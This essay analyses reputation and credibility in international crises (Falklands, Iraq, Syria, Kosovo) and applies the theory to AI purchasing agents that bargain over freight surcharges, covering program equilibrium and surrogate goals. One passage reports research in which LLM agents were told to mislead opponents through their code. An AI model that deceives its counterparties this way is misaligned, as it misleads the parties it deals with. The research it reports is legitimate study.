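Tang argued in 2005 that states cannot acquire a reputation for weakness because they live under anarchy, meaning that no authority above them enforces promises or rescues victims. A government that wrongly assumes an opponent is weak may lose a war, so it is safer to assume that every opponent will fight, whatever it did last time. But governments do sometimes gamble on an opponent's weakness, as Argentina did in 1982. The argument also applies poorly to commerce. A haulier that misjudges the retailer loses a customer, which it can usually survive, and it can fall back on contracts and courts.

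The four disagree most clearly about firmness. Mercer thinks an adversary will attribute firmness to character, so a state can earn a reputation for resolve by fighting. The other three sceptics give no reason to treat a record of firmness differently from one of retreat. If firm states faced fewer challenges than usual, while states that had backed down faced no more than usual, Mercer would be right and the others wrong.

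Mercer's argument also requires observers to be irrational in a way that Press's does not. In the example of the twenty hauliers, the seventeenth demand had a 40% chance of raising the agent's reputation to 0.125 and a 60% chance of cutting it to zero, for an average of 0.05, where it started. Under Bayes' rule, gains and losses always balance like this, so an observer who thinks better of an actor for standing firm must think worse of it for yielding. Mercer's adversaries raise their estimate after firmness and leave it unchanged after a retreat, so over many disputes they would come to overestimate nearly everyone's resolve. People may well reason this way, but evidence that leaders calculate soberly, such as Press's, counts against Mercer as well as Schelling.

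### Where estimates of interests come from

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object to treating past conduct and present interests as competing explanations. Leaders can count an opponent's army divisions, but they cannot observe how much it cares about an island, so they have to estimate that partly from its past conduct. In the models too, a challenger learns about the defender's interests from a concession.

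Suppose a second supplier does not know whether moving the orders would cost the retailer $1,000 or $5,000. It reads in the log that the retailer's agent paid a $2,000 surcharge. An agent thinking only of that dispute would have left if leaving cost $1,000, so the supplier concludes that the cost is $5,000. Two months later, the supplier's agent plans its own surcharge and writes in a memo that the retailer is unlikely to leave because switching would cost about $5,000. A historian who found the memo would count it as evidence for current calculus because it mentions only the present cost, even though the supplier inferred that cost from the log.

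Press accepted that if a decision-maker used an adversary's history to assess its interests or power, this would be evidence that reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that in his case studies he concentrates on whether leaders cited past crises to justify their predictions, and pays much less attention to this indirect route. Dafoe and colleagues describe evidence that a search for cited crises could miss. When an official calls a foreign leader weak or unreliable because of something the leader did, the official has drawn a conclusion about reputation, even if the minutes record the word without the reason.

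Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) use Saddam Hussein as an example in *What American Credibility Myth?*. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he doubted that the United States would accept the losses needed to overthrow him. He based this judgement about American interests on two decades of American conduct. He cited the withdrawal from Lebanon after the killing of marines there in 1983 as proof that "all strong men have an Achilles heel". The decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991, the departure from Somalia and the reluctance to risk casualties over Kosovo all strengthened his view. He presumably welcomed these retreats but still attributed them to American character, which under Mercer's theory an adversary would not do.

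Harvey and Mitton add that Press, Mercer and Hopf refuted a theory that hardly anyone held. They know of no prominent deterrence theorist who thinks past behaviour alone determines credibility, or that a state should fight for its reputation regardless of power and interests. They have a point, since Schelling put limits on how far one commitment depends on another. But politicians have been less careful, and the sceptics were arguing against them too.

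The objection matters less when an observer can easily learn the interests directly. If freight rates are public, the second supplier can work out the $5,000 without opening the log, and it learns nothing from the earlier payment. Press's evidence on the 1930s is less vulnerable for a similar reason, because German leaders could estimate the military balance without consulting the history of British promises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have a stronger case when the observer doesn't know how much loss an opponent will tolerate.

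### Why crisis documents can miss a reputation

The Falklands case also shows that the timing of the evidence matters. Costa Mendez drew his lesson from Britain's earlier colonial disputes before Argentina invaded, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that British conduct was discussed only in that period. Argentine representatives kept repeating that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A historian who read only the papers written between the invasion and the British task force's arrival would find many statements about British interests but no direct evidence that Britain's reputation had mattered.

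Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo borrow their general explanation from the political scientist James Fearon. Leaders in a crisis concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and the tone of the latest note, because they have already taken the opponent's past into account. That past should therefore mainly affect whether a crisis happens at all, which is a matter of general deterrence. Argentine leaders were reluctant to commit to invading the Falklands, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think it easy to imagine that a firmer British record would have prevented the crisis.

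The example is good evidence that a government used the record, but weaker evidence that the record was decisive. The Falklands were a small territory some 8,000 miles from London, so the junta had a present-day reason to expect little resistance and might have reached the same conclusion without Suez. The record also misled the junta, which had classed the Falklands with the colonies Britain had given up and discovered after invading that the British did not think of the islands as a colony.

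Dafoe and colleagues argue that crisis papers can also mislead because people in a meeting rarely state what everyone already knows, and an opponent's reputation is usually common knowledge by the time a crisis starts. This might explain the odd contrast in Press's archives. Officials had to argue about their own country's reputation because it affected a choice they were about to make, whereas they could take the Soviet Union's reputation as known.

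The other problem is selection, because leaders who expect a retreat to ruin their reputation try hard to avoid one. The retreats that occur are therefore more often ones where little reputation was at stake. Researchers who study them will find little damage, even if backing down would have badly damaged leaders' reputations in the disputes where they stood firm.

### The sceptics' reply

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ask why so many leaders have been willing to fight for reputations for resolve if such reputations do not form. Mercer (2013), in *Emotion and Strategy in the Korean War*, attributes the needless worry to emotion, because people use their feelings as evidence. Acheson, for example, could take his own anxiety as a sign that allies doubted him. That would explain why a mistaken belief persists, but a leader whose belief was correct would feel much the same.

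Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose work on American threats had prompted Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's 2016 article, replied a week later in War on the Rocks with *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016). She conceded that few targets would take American demands seriously if the United States never followed through on anything. But she disputed what she calls the "take-action" theory, which holds that a state's next threat will work if it carries out the current one and fail if it doesn't. She found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always carried out the threats it made in crises to force another state to change its behaviour, yet after the Cold War such threats still failed more often than not.

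Her finding shows that a perfect record is not enough to make a threat work. It cannot show how much damage a broken threat would do, because her cases include none. The effect of a strong reputation can also be missed if we only count refusals. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that leaders adjust their demands to reputations, and a state that others believe may ask for more and be refused just as often. A purchasing agent known for walking away from deals might demand a 10% discount where one with a weaker reputation would ask for 2%, and be refused equally often while doing much better overall.

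Pfundstein Chamberlain also distinguished three kinds of resolve: the willingness to start military action, to bear losses once it has begun, and to inflict violence on the opponent. Saddam Hussein could therefore believe the American threat and still resist, because he doubted that the United States would bear or inflict the losses needed to remove him. This answers the claim that he resisted because earlier American threats had been empty. But his doubts came from watching how the United States had behaved, which supports Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's larger point that past actions matter. Her other objection, that their statistics record who won earlier disputes and not what observers concluded from them, is harder to dismiss.

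The Syrian case brought the argument to a wider public. In 2012 President Obama warned the Syrian government that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". In *Bad Reputation* (2013), Mercer urged him not to let fear of seeming irresolute drive him to disaster, and called reputations "mostly imaginary". In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people. Obama threatened air strikes and sought authority from Congress, and Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Harvey and Mitton count this as a success for a credible threat, helped by earlier US actions in Iraq.

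Their account partly supports both sides. The United States had left 11 earlier chemical attacks unanswered, and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, ignored the warning, as one would expect if he was judging the United States by that record. Yet once warships were in place and a Senate committee had voted for strikes, the threat worked despite the same poor record. This fits Press's claim about behaviour during crises and is roughly what Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument about timing predicts.

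Press's narrower claim, that fresh evidence about power and interests can outweigh a history of bluffing in a crisis, therefore holds up well. His documents do not establish his stronger conclusion, though, that a threat is credible if and only if enough power and interest stand behind it. Mercer's prediction that adversaries will attribute a retreat to circumstances looks weaker. Saddam Hussein and the Argentine junta both welcomed retreats and read them as signs of character, although these cases are well known partly because the judgements ended in disaster. An adversary who blamed circumstances for a retreat and did nothing would leave historians little evidence. Few people on either side still defend the idea that every commitment depends on every other, and Harvey and Mitton agree that fighting only for reputation is foolish.

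If the record can shape an estimate of interests without leaving any trace in the documents, as the first objection holds, then its absence from the documents is not evidence that it had no effect. Those who make the objection therefore need another way to test whether the record matters, which is why Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo turned to statistics on which states face new challenges. Software allows a more direct test. An experimenter can give two copies of a supplier's agent the same dispute with the retailer and show the log to only one of them. If that copy asks for more, the log made the difference, even if the copy's stated reasons mention only switching costs.

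## The case that agents can be credible without displays of toughness

A display of toughness is useful only because opponents cannot see an actor's resolve. If suppliers could see the retailer's resolve, the retailer would gain nothing by spending $5,000 to avoid a $2,000 surcharge. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* gives the usual logic that, to be believed, an actor must do something an unresolved actor would not do even if it would convince everyone of its resolve. The act must therefore hurt the actor enough to deter bluffers.

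Suppose three other suppliers will each add a $2,000 surcharge unless they think the retailer would leave. A retailer that wouldn't leave would spend up to $6,000 to convince them otherwise, so a display of toughness that would cost such a retailer less than $6,000 doesn't prove that a retailer would leave. But a retailer that could leave cheaply might have a written offer from a rival haulier at the same rates, which it could email to the suppliers at almost no cost.

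An agent that can easily reveal what it will do, or bind itself to do it, does not need to fight to be credible. Trager (2024) notes in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that scholars have described several ways in which diplomacy without direct costs can change what states believe about each other's intentions. Software agents offer additional ways that states lack, because a company can publish its agent's decision rule or change the agent's goals.

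### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz has each player submit a program to a shared computer, which runs them all. Each program is also a text file, so the others can read it before they choose their actions. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the basic idea to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s.

Suppose the retailer and a haulier agree on a rate for the year, and each can keep the deal or cheat. The haulier cheats by adding charges, and the retailer by giving its most profitable loads to another haulier. The table shows what each gains in thousands of dollars, with the retailer's gain first.

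| | Haulier keeps the deal | Haulier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Retailer cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn 1. But if both submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal; otherwise cheat," the files match and both earn 3. If the haulier submits a different program, the retailer's program cheats and the haulier earns at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

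This works even if neither side has a record or expects to deal with the other again. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) points out that the standard result on cooperation relies on patient players who meet repeatedly, and considers what can be done in games that people play only once. A program that the other side can read works even in the last transaction before the retailer closes.

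A program that the other side can read can also make a threat credible. The threat to move the orders failed because the agent would rather pay when the moment came. Programming the agent to leave if the haulier adds a surcharge removes that later choice. If the haulier reads the program and believes the agent will follow it, it will not ask for a surcharge. The retailer then gets the benefit of being a commitment type without having resisted anyone or spent the $5,000.

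But the haulier can use the same device. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. Suppose the haulier would lose $2,000 if the retailer left. The haulier can always secure zero by not asking, and the retailer can always limit its loss to $2,000 by paying. The theorem therefore allows both an outcome in which the haulier never asks and one in which it asks and the retailer pays, so readable programs make commitments believable without determining which side gets its way.

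Rival commitments can also be incompatible. If the haulier submits "always add the surcharge" and the retailer submits "always leave if there is one", the retailer loses $5,000 and the haulier loses $2,000. Both would have preferred a deal, with or without the surcharge. The retailer could make an exception for hauliers whose programs cannot back down, but then every haulier would want to submit one.

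In Tennenholtz's equilibria, two programs cooperate only if their code is identical. If one programmer renames a variable, both programs cheat, even if they were meant to cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls these equilibria "very brittle" and prefers programs that respond to each other's behaviour instead of the wording of the code.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one alternative, a program that keeps the deal only if it can find a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will keep it too. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though they seem stuck because each needs a proof about the other.

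Another alternative is a program that runs its opponent and copies what it does. Two programs that each ran the other would never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that has a small chance of cooperating without running its opponent. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations has about 20 links on average, and a program that always cheats can exploit it only 5% of the time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. With three or more players, the simulations can multiply because each program has to run several others, each of which does the same.

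These repairs do not make all cooperative programs compatible. The identical-copy program cheats against the proof-seeking program because their code differs, so the proof-seeking program finds no proof of cooperation and cheats too. Companies that wanted to use such programs would probably have to agree on a standard first.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer runs exactly the programs that the players submit. He adds that it need not have the authority to carry out the actions the programs select. The retailer's program might return "leave", but somebody at the retailer would still have to sign with another haulier.

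A supplier that reads the program must also check that the published code is complete, that it is the code actually running, that the retailer cannot replace or override it before the dispute, and that its output actually moves the orders. Special hardware can certify which software it has loaded, but a manager can still cancel the move by phone.

A prompt proves even less, because the retailer could show suppliers one that says "never pay a surcharge" and run the agent on another. Even if the prompt is genuine, the language model may misapply it, and the agent's conduct also depends on whatever else the retailer gives the model to read.

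Then the supplier has to interpret the code correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the comments and informative class names were removed, and 84% when all the names were scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of one in eight is large for this purpose, because in Adolph and Wolfstetter's model even a tiny chance of misreading a plan made commitment worthless.

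Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other over ten rounds, and told some of the agents to mislead opponents through their code. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. This is mildly reassuring, though all the agents used one model, Kimi K2, and each pairing was run ten times. Each program could read its opponent's current code when it ran, but the agent writing it could see only the opponent's code from the previous round. Similarly, a supplier that studies an agent's prompt from last month learns something useful about the agent's past, but the agent has not committed itself to anything.

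Partial access may still help. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that learn something about an opponent without seeing all its code, as someone might by questioning a deployed model. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. But the retailer might not welcome such questions, because a supplier that can test the agent with invented surcharges can learn both whether it would leave over $2,000 and the most it would pay.

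### Deposits and contracts

An agent that cannot prove what it will do can sometimes raise the cost of doing anything else. In escrow, a third party holds money and releases it when a stated condition is met. Suppose the retailer deposits $4,000 in escrow, which it will forfeit to a charity if it pays the surcharge. Paying would then cost $6,000 in total, while leaving would still cost $5,000, so the agent would leave. Any deposit above $3,000 would have this effect. If the haulier believes the arrangement and does not ask for the surcharge, the retailer gets the deposit back and loses only the escrow fee and some interest.

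A deposit forfeited to the haulier would be useless, because the haulier could hand it back as part of a settlement. Naming a charity instead might not solve the problem, because the charity gets nothing if the retailer leaves and so would gain by accepting $1,000 to waive its claim. The retailer would then spend $3,000 in all, less than the $5,000 it would spend on leaving. A haulier that foresees this will ask for the surcharge anyway, so the deposit works only if nobody can waive the condition.

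The third party must also be able to tell whether the condition has been met. If the contract says "surcharge", the haulier can get around it by adding a handling fee or raising its base rate. And if the haulier had already committed itself to asking for a surcharge, the retailer would still have to leave, as with the colliding programs.

A contract that fixes the haulier's rate for the year avoids some of this. Adding a surcharge would break the contract, and a court could order repayment whether or not the retailer would have left. But the haulier has to agree to the contract and will probably want something in return. Enforcing it may also cost more than $2,000, in which case the haulier again has to guess what the retailer would do, this time whether it would go to court.

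### Surrogate goals

An agent may face threats as well as make them, and its principal may want it to look tough mainly because those threats would do a lot of damage if opponents carried them out. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study a way to reduce the damage without making the agent tougher. A surrogate goal, an idea they credit to Tobias Baumann, is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that opponents can threaten something harmless instead.

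Suppose a supplier threatens to spend $1,000 on advertisements attacking a retailer unless the retailer's AI agent pays $2,000. The advertisements would cost the retailer $8,000 in lost sales. The retailer instructs its agent to care as much about the supplier burning $1,000 of its own money as about the advertisements. The supplier can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses to pay and the supplier carries out this threat, the retailer loses nothing.

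The table assumes that the supplier always carries out its threat when the agent refuses. It shows average results for each side.

| Threat | Chance that the agent gives in | Supplier | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 40% | +$200 | −$5,600 |
| Burning $1,000, with equal concern | 40% | +$200 | −$800 |
| Burning $1,000, with too little concern | 20% | −$400 | −$400 |
| Burning $1,000, with too much concern | 60% | +$800 | −$1,200 |

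If the agent cares as much about the burning as about the advertisements, bargaining is otherwise unchanged, and the supplier does as well as before. If the agent cares too little about the burning, the supplier will go back to the advertisements. If it cares too much, threats become more profitable, and other suppliers may start making them. The two threats must also cost the supplier the same amount. Burning $1,500 would leave it $100 worse off on average, so it would prefer the advertisements.

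Even when the costs and the concern match exactly, the supplier has no positive reason to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But an opponent who has never heard of surrogate goals then faces a tougher agent than the principal intended, and may carry out more harmful threats.

Credibility is the hardest condition to meet. Once the supplier has switched to burning money, the retailer would be better off with an agent that always refused to pay. The supplier therefore has reason to doubt that the agent really cares whether money is burned, and checking what a language model cares about is harder than checking a rule written in code. Still, the supplier has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a policy of never paying, because a properly implemented surrogate goal does not make the supplier worse off.

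An agent with a surrogate goal can still back down. In the example, it still pays 40% of the time, and other suppliers can read about those payments. The surrogate goal would protect the retailer when neither side backs down. That would make a reputation for resolve less necessary, but it would not improve that reputation.

### The test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models would respond to a surrogate threat the way they responded to an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as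 a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The models were from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, which was already old when the paper appeared. Before any intervention, some seemed unwilling ever to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers adjusted the prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent gives in.

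They compared four methods:

- The simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which the response to a surrogate threat matched the response to the ordinary one.
- The three-step method asked a model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
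- The last method was the same, but used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision sees only the ordinary threat. If the earlier steps have worked, it will respond with the same probabilities as before.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, and the three-step method was a close second. The simple prompt did much worse and also disrupted the models' responses to ordinary threats. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threat, so the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios with that model.

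The methods also had side effects, such as making agents more willing to spend their owners' money to prevent burning when there was no threat to deter. On 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10% when they did not. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method on balance.

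The experiment shows that a model can imitate equal concern fairly closely, at least when it only has to choose between giving in and refusing. The experiment included no opponent who could choose between the two threats, so it is still unknown whether a real supplier would believe the agent and switch to burning money, or whether the supplier would extract more or less than before.

### Conceding openly to keep threats believable

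An agent can earn credibility in the way Sartori describes without giving others access to its code or goals. They need only a record of what it said and what it then did. According to the publisher's summary of *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (Sartori 2007), states in effect trade issues over time, conceding more often on matters they care less about and getting their way more often on those that matter more. A state may even concede when a bluff could have worked, to keep its later threats believable.

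Suppose the retailer faces ten $2,000 surcharges in a year. In three cases, another haulier has spare trucks, so leaving would cost only $1,000. In the other seven, leaving would cost $5,000. Only the agent knows which cases are which. As in the earlier examples, a haulier drops the surcharge if it thinks the chance of losing the retailer is above 50%.

An agent that threatens to leave all ten times will actually leave only three times. Once hauliers know this, they ignore its threats, so the retailer pays seven surcharges and leaves three times, at a total cost of $17,000. An agent that threatens only when it will leave, and otherwise says that it will pay, also pays seven surcharges. But the three hauliers it threatens believe it and drop their surcharges, so the total is $14,000.

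The open concessions and the failed bluffs cost the same $14,000 in surcharges. In the Kreps–Wilson model, they would also do the same damage to the agent's credibility. On Sartori's account, only the bluffs damage it, and the open concessions help explain why the agent's three threats work.

However, an agent that others believe could also bluff successfully. In Sartori's theory, the prospect of losing credibility if a bluff fails deters bluffing. To see how long that loss has to last, suppose one haulier in four cannot drop its surcharge whatever it believes. A bluff then has a 75% chance of saving $2,000, worth $1,500 on average, and a 25% chance of being exposed. While nobody believes the agent, it loses an average of $225 per dispute, because it has to leave hauliers that would otherwise have dropped their surcharges. Honesty is more profitable only if the agent would lose its credibility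 for at least 27 disputes after being exposed, or nearly three years at this rate.

That is a long time for market participants to remember one bluff. The period is shorter if a bluff is more likely to be exposed or if believable threats save more money. Sartori's theory works best when the issues conceded are minor compared with those at stake later. But an agent has little reason to be honest if its principal can rename it after a bluff or if it expects only a few more disputes. Trager adds that in highly adversarial settings, threats without direct costs sometimes cannot change the other side's beliefs at all.

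### What an honest concession tells the next opponent

An honest agent also shows others when they can press it for concessions, even if it says nothing. If it always threatens to leave when it is prepared to, hauliers can infer from its silence that it isn't. The pattern that makes its threats believable therefore also reveals when its resolve is low.

Sartori's *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016) models part of this problem. A defender faces two disputes, and its resolve may change between them. A challenger chooses between a generous offer that any defender would accept and a low one that only an irresolute defender would accept. In the equilibrium where reputations matter, an irresolute defender accepts the low offer in the first dispute and receives another low offer in the second.

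In a freight example, a haulier chooses between demanding a $1,000 surcharge, which the retailer will always pay, and a $5,000 surcharge, which the retailer will pay only if it cannot leave cheaply. If the retailer's custom is worth $3,000 to the haulier, the larger demand is better for the haulier whenever it thinks the chance that the retailer can leave cheaply is below one half. Suppose the retailer's situation stays the same from one dispute to the next 80% of the time. If the retailer's agent honestly admits in one dispute that the retailer cannot leave cheaply, the haulier will see only a 20% chance that it can in the next, and will demand $5,000. The agent then expects to lose $3,200 more than an agent that hauliers think can leave cheaply.

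If the situation were equally likely to change or stay the same, the next haulier would learn nothing from the admission. This is why the reply does not refute Sartori's earlier theory, in which states' situations change over time. An honest concession does little harm when resolve varies a lot between disputes, but much more when it lasts. In her later model, conceding weakens an irresolute defender's position in the next dispute, so the first challenger has to offer slightly better terms to make the concession worthwhile.

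Conceding may hurt an AI agent in later disputes more often than it hurts a state. If the agent's resolve depends on which hauliers have spare trucks that month, one honest concession reveals little about the next dispute. But if it follows a standing instruction to accept any surcharge under $3,000, every copy has the same limit, and an agent that answers honestly when asked about it invites a demand for $2,999. Opponents have also taken advantage of language-model agents whose restraint they could predict. The retailer can reduce this problem without making its agent dishonest by basing the limit on its actual costs in each dispute and telling the agent to decline questions about what it would pay. It still can't hide that the agent has a limit, because the log records the payments.

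## Whether states and people who yield are challenged more often

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo believed that crisis archives can hide the influence of past conduct, so they counted challenges instead. *Revisiting Reputation* uses a dataset of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to open fighting. If the sceptics are right, a country that has recently backed down should face new disputes no more often than other countries.

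For each pair of countries in each year, the researchers recorded separately whether each country started a dispute with the other. They tracked who started each dispute because a country that has backed down may pick a fight to repair its image, as earlier research had found among long-standing rivals. Otherwise, those fights could be mistaken for challenges from others.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo treated a country as having yielded if it gave way without using force. They did not count stalemates, compromises or lost wars, since observers could see these as signs of either weakness or resolve. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but showed that it would fight a stronger army. A country's score for yielding is 1 in the following year and drops by 0.1 each year after that, so a retreat in 1950 counts fully in 1951, half in 1956 and not at all from 1961. This rate of decay is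 assumed rather than based on a measure of how long governments remember, though they also tried other rates.

A second measure also counts the country's other disputes. It subtracts victories won by force from retreats and divides by the total number of disputes, giving recent ones more weight. A country that yielded last year (weight 0.9), reached a stalemate two years ago (0.8) and won by force five years ago (0.5) would score (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both measures gave much the same results.

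Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then controlled for other things that make disputes more or less likely, including the two countries' power, how democratic they were, whether they were allies or major powers, and whether they shared a border or lay within 150 miles of each other by sea. The most important control is the number of disputes the target had been in over the previous ten years. A country that is often in disputes has more chances to yield and also faces more challenges, even if nobody pays attention to how the earlier ones ended. Without this control, a country that had yielded the year before was over two and a half times as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded in ten years. With it, the country was still more than twice as likely.

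| What the country did | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with no yielding in ten years | More than twice as likely to face a challenge |
| The same, leaving out the opponent it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year | More than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge |
| Yielded over something else last year | A much smaller increase in territorial challenges, which could be due to chance |
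| Won no dispute by force in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% more likely to face a challenge |

The first row is evidence against all the sceptics, and the last is evidence against all of them except Mercer, who expected adversaries to remember firmness but excuse retreats. The result on firmness is more fragile because it disappears without the control for past disputes. That may be because countries that win by force also tend to be in a lot of disputes.

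Countries whose leader had left office since they backed down faced about as many new challenges as those whose leader had stayed. This conflicts with the idea that a country can repair its credibility by replacing the leader who damaged it.

The 60% figure may be the most relevant for a purchasing agent with a public log, because it concerns observers who had no part in the original dispute. A modest change in each observer's behaviour can add up when there are many of them. If a state has 30 such observers, and each has an independent 1% chance of challenging it in a given year, it would face at least one challenge in about 26% of years. Raising each observer's chance by 60%, to 1.6%, brings that to about 38%.

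### Hidden weakness and selection

A retreat and a later challenge can also have a common cause. Suppose one state in five is in a weak spell lasting several years, perhaps because its army is demoralised or its government is divided. In any year, such a state has a 30% chance of yielding to somebody, and any given neighbour has a 6% chance of challenging it. For other states the figures are 5% and 2%. The neighbours see the weakness directly and ignore whether the state has yielded before.

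Even though a state's record has no effect in this example, a given neighbour will challenge a state that yielded last year about 4.4% of the time and one that did not about 2.6% of the time, because most of the states that yielded are weak. The first figure is about two thirds higher than the second, which is slightly more than the effect Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found among observers.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this problem by controlling for an index of each country's population, economy and armed forces, but they don't control for morale or political division. In one version of the analysis, they also compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years, and yielding still predicted challenges. That comparison rules out permanent weakness as the explanation, but not weakness that lasts five years.

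The fifteenfold figure needs particular caution because a country with a contested border has more occasions to back down over territory, and its neighbours have more reason to make territorial demands, whether or not they remember a retreat. General weakness doesn't easily explain the pattern, though, since it should invite challenges of every kind, and retreats over other issues had little effect on territorial disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found much the same pattern for disputes over who governs a country, but not for disputes over policy, possibly because policy disputes are so varied.

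The finding on leaders fits either explanation. A country's reputation should survive a change of leader if observers judge the country and not the leader, but a demoralised army would also remain demoralised under a new leader.

Fearon has raised the separate problem of selection in work on deterrence. Governments choose which disputes to start, and a reputation may affect those choices, so the disputes that happen are a biased sample. Suppose one retailer is known for paying surcharges and another for leaving hauliers that impose them. All twenty hauliers try a surcharge on the first retailer, and ten drop it when the retailer objects. Only four try one on the second, because they badly need the money, and two of those drop it. Each retailer wins half its disputes. Someone who looked only at those disputes would conclude that the second retailer's reputation had no effect, although it had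 deterred sixteen hauliers from trying a surcharge.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoid this mistake by including the years in which nothing happened, but they cannot avoid selection in who backs down. Leaders avoid the retreats that look most damaging, so the measured effect is smaller than the damage an average retreat would do. Hidden weakness makes the measured effect too large, because it leads states to back down and also invites challenges. Nobody knows which error is bigger, so "more than twice as likely" is better evidence that yielding and later challenges are correlated than of how many challenges a retreat causes.

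### Earlier statistics and three American crises

Before Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, the best-known statistical evidence that reputation matters came from Paul Huth and his co-authors. They repeatedly found that a state that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in its next dealings with the same opponent. Their studies covered either long-running rivalries or extended deterrence, which means discouraging an attack on somebody else, usually an ally. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that rivalries are an easy test for reputation because the same two states meet again, often over the same issue.

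Fearon objected to the comparison group in these studies, in which Huth and his colleagues had combined states that had bargained well in an earlier crisis with states that had no earlier crisis. Two states with no history of crises may have little to fight about. If so, any history of crises would look harmful by comparison, which might help explain why the studies also found a penalty for past bullying.

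Other results are mixed. Joseph Grieco found that countries that had failed to use force in past crises were more likely to face another challenge from the same opponent, as one would expect if reputation matters, but that countries that had been defeated were less likely to. A defeated country may have little left that the winner wants, or the winner may have already settled the matter by force. Vesna Danilovic found that a state's interests in a dispute predicted the success of extended deterrence better than its reputation did. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results are compatible with hers, since yielding had a smaller effect than many traditional measures of power and geography.

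These statistics can't show whether an opponent drew a conclusion from a retreat. Harvey and Mitton looked for such conclusions in the American confrontations over Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. In Bosnia, the UN and NATO had spent years making threats and then backing down or ending air strikes early. In late August 1995, NATO began its largest operation up to that time. After the first strikes, the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, accepted two of NATO's three demands but refused to withdraw his heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. NATO resumed bombing on 5 September, and nine days later the Serb leaders agreed to withdraw the weapons. Harvey and Mitton argue that the earlier retreats had given Mladic good reason to think the bombing would stop.

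The Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic had watched all this. In late 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned him that NATO would bomb Serbia over Kosovo. According to one account, Milosevic replied that he was sure "the bombing will be very polite". NATO then bombed for 78 days. A scholar quoted by Harvey and Mitton thinks Milosevic had probably taken into account how limited the 1995 campaign was. If so, the same campaign that made Mladic give way encouraged Milosevic to hold out. Observers learn from a display of toughness both that an actor will resist and how far it went last time.

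Saddam Hussein seems to have reasoned similarly in 2003. He expected either air strikes without an invasion, as in 1998, or an invasion that stopped short of Baghdad, as in 1991. The Americans had used force both times, so he could have made this mistake without thinking that they always backed down.

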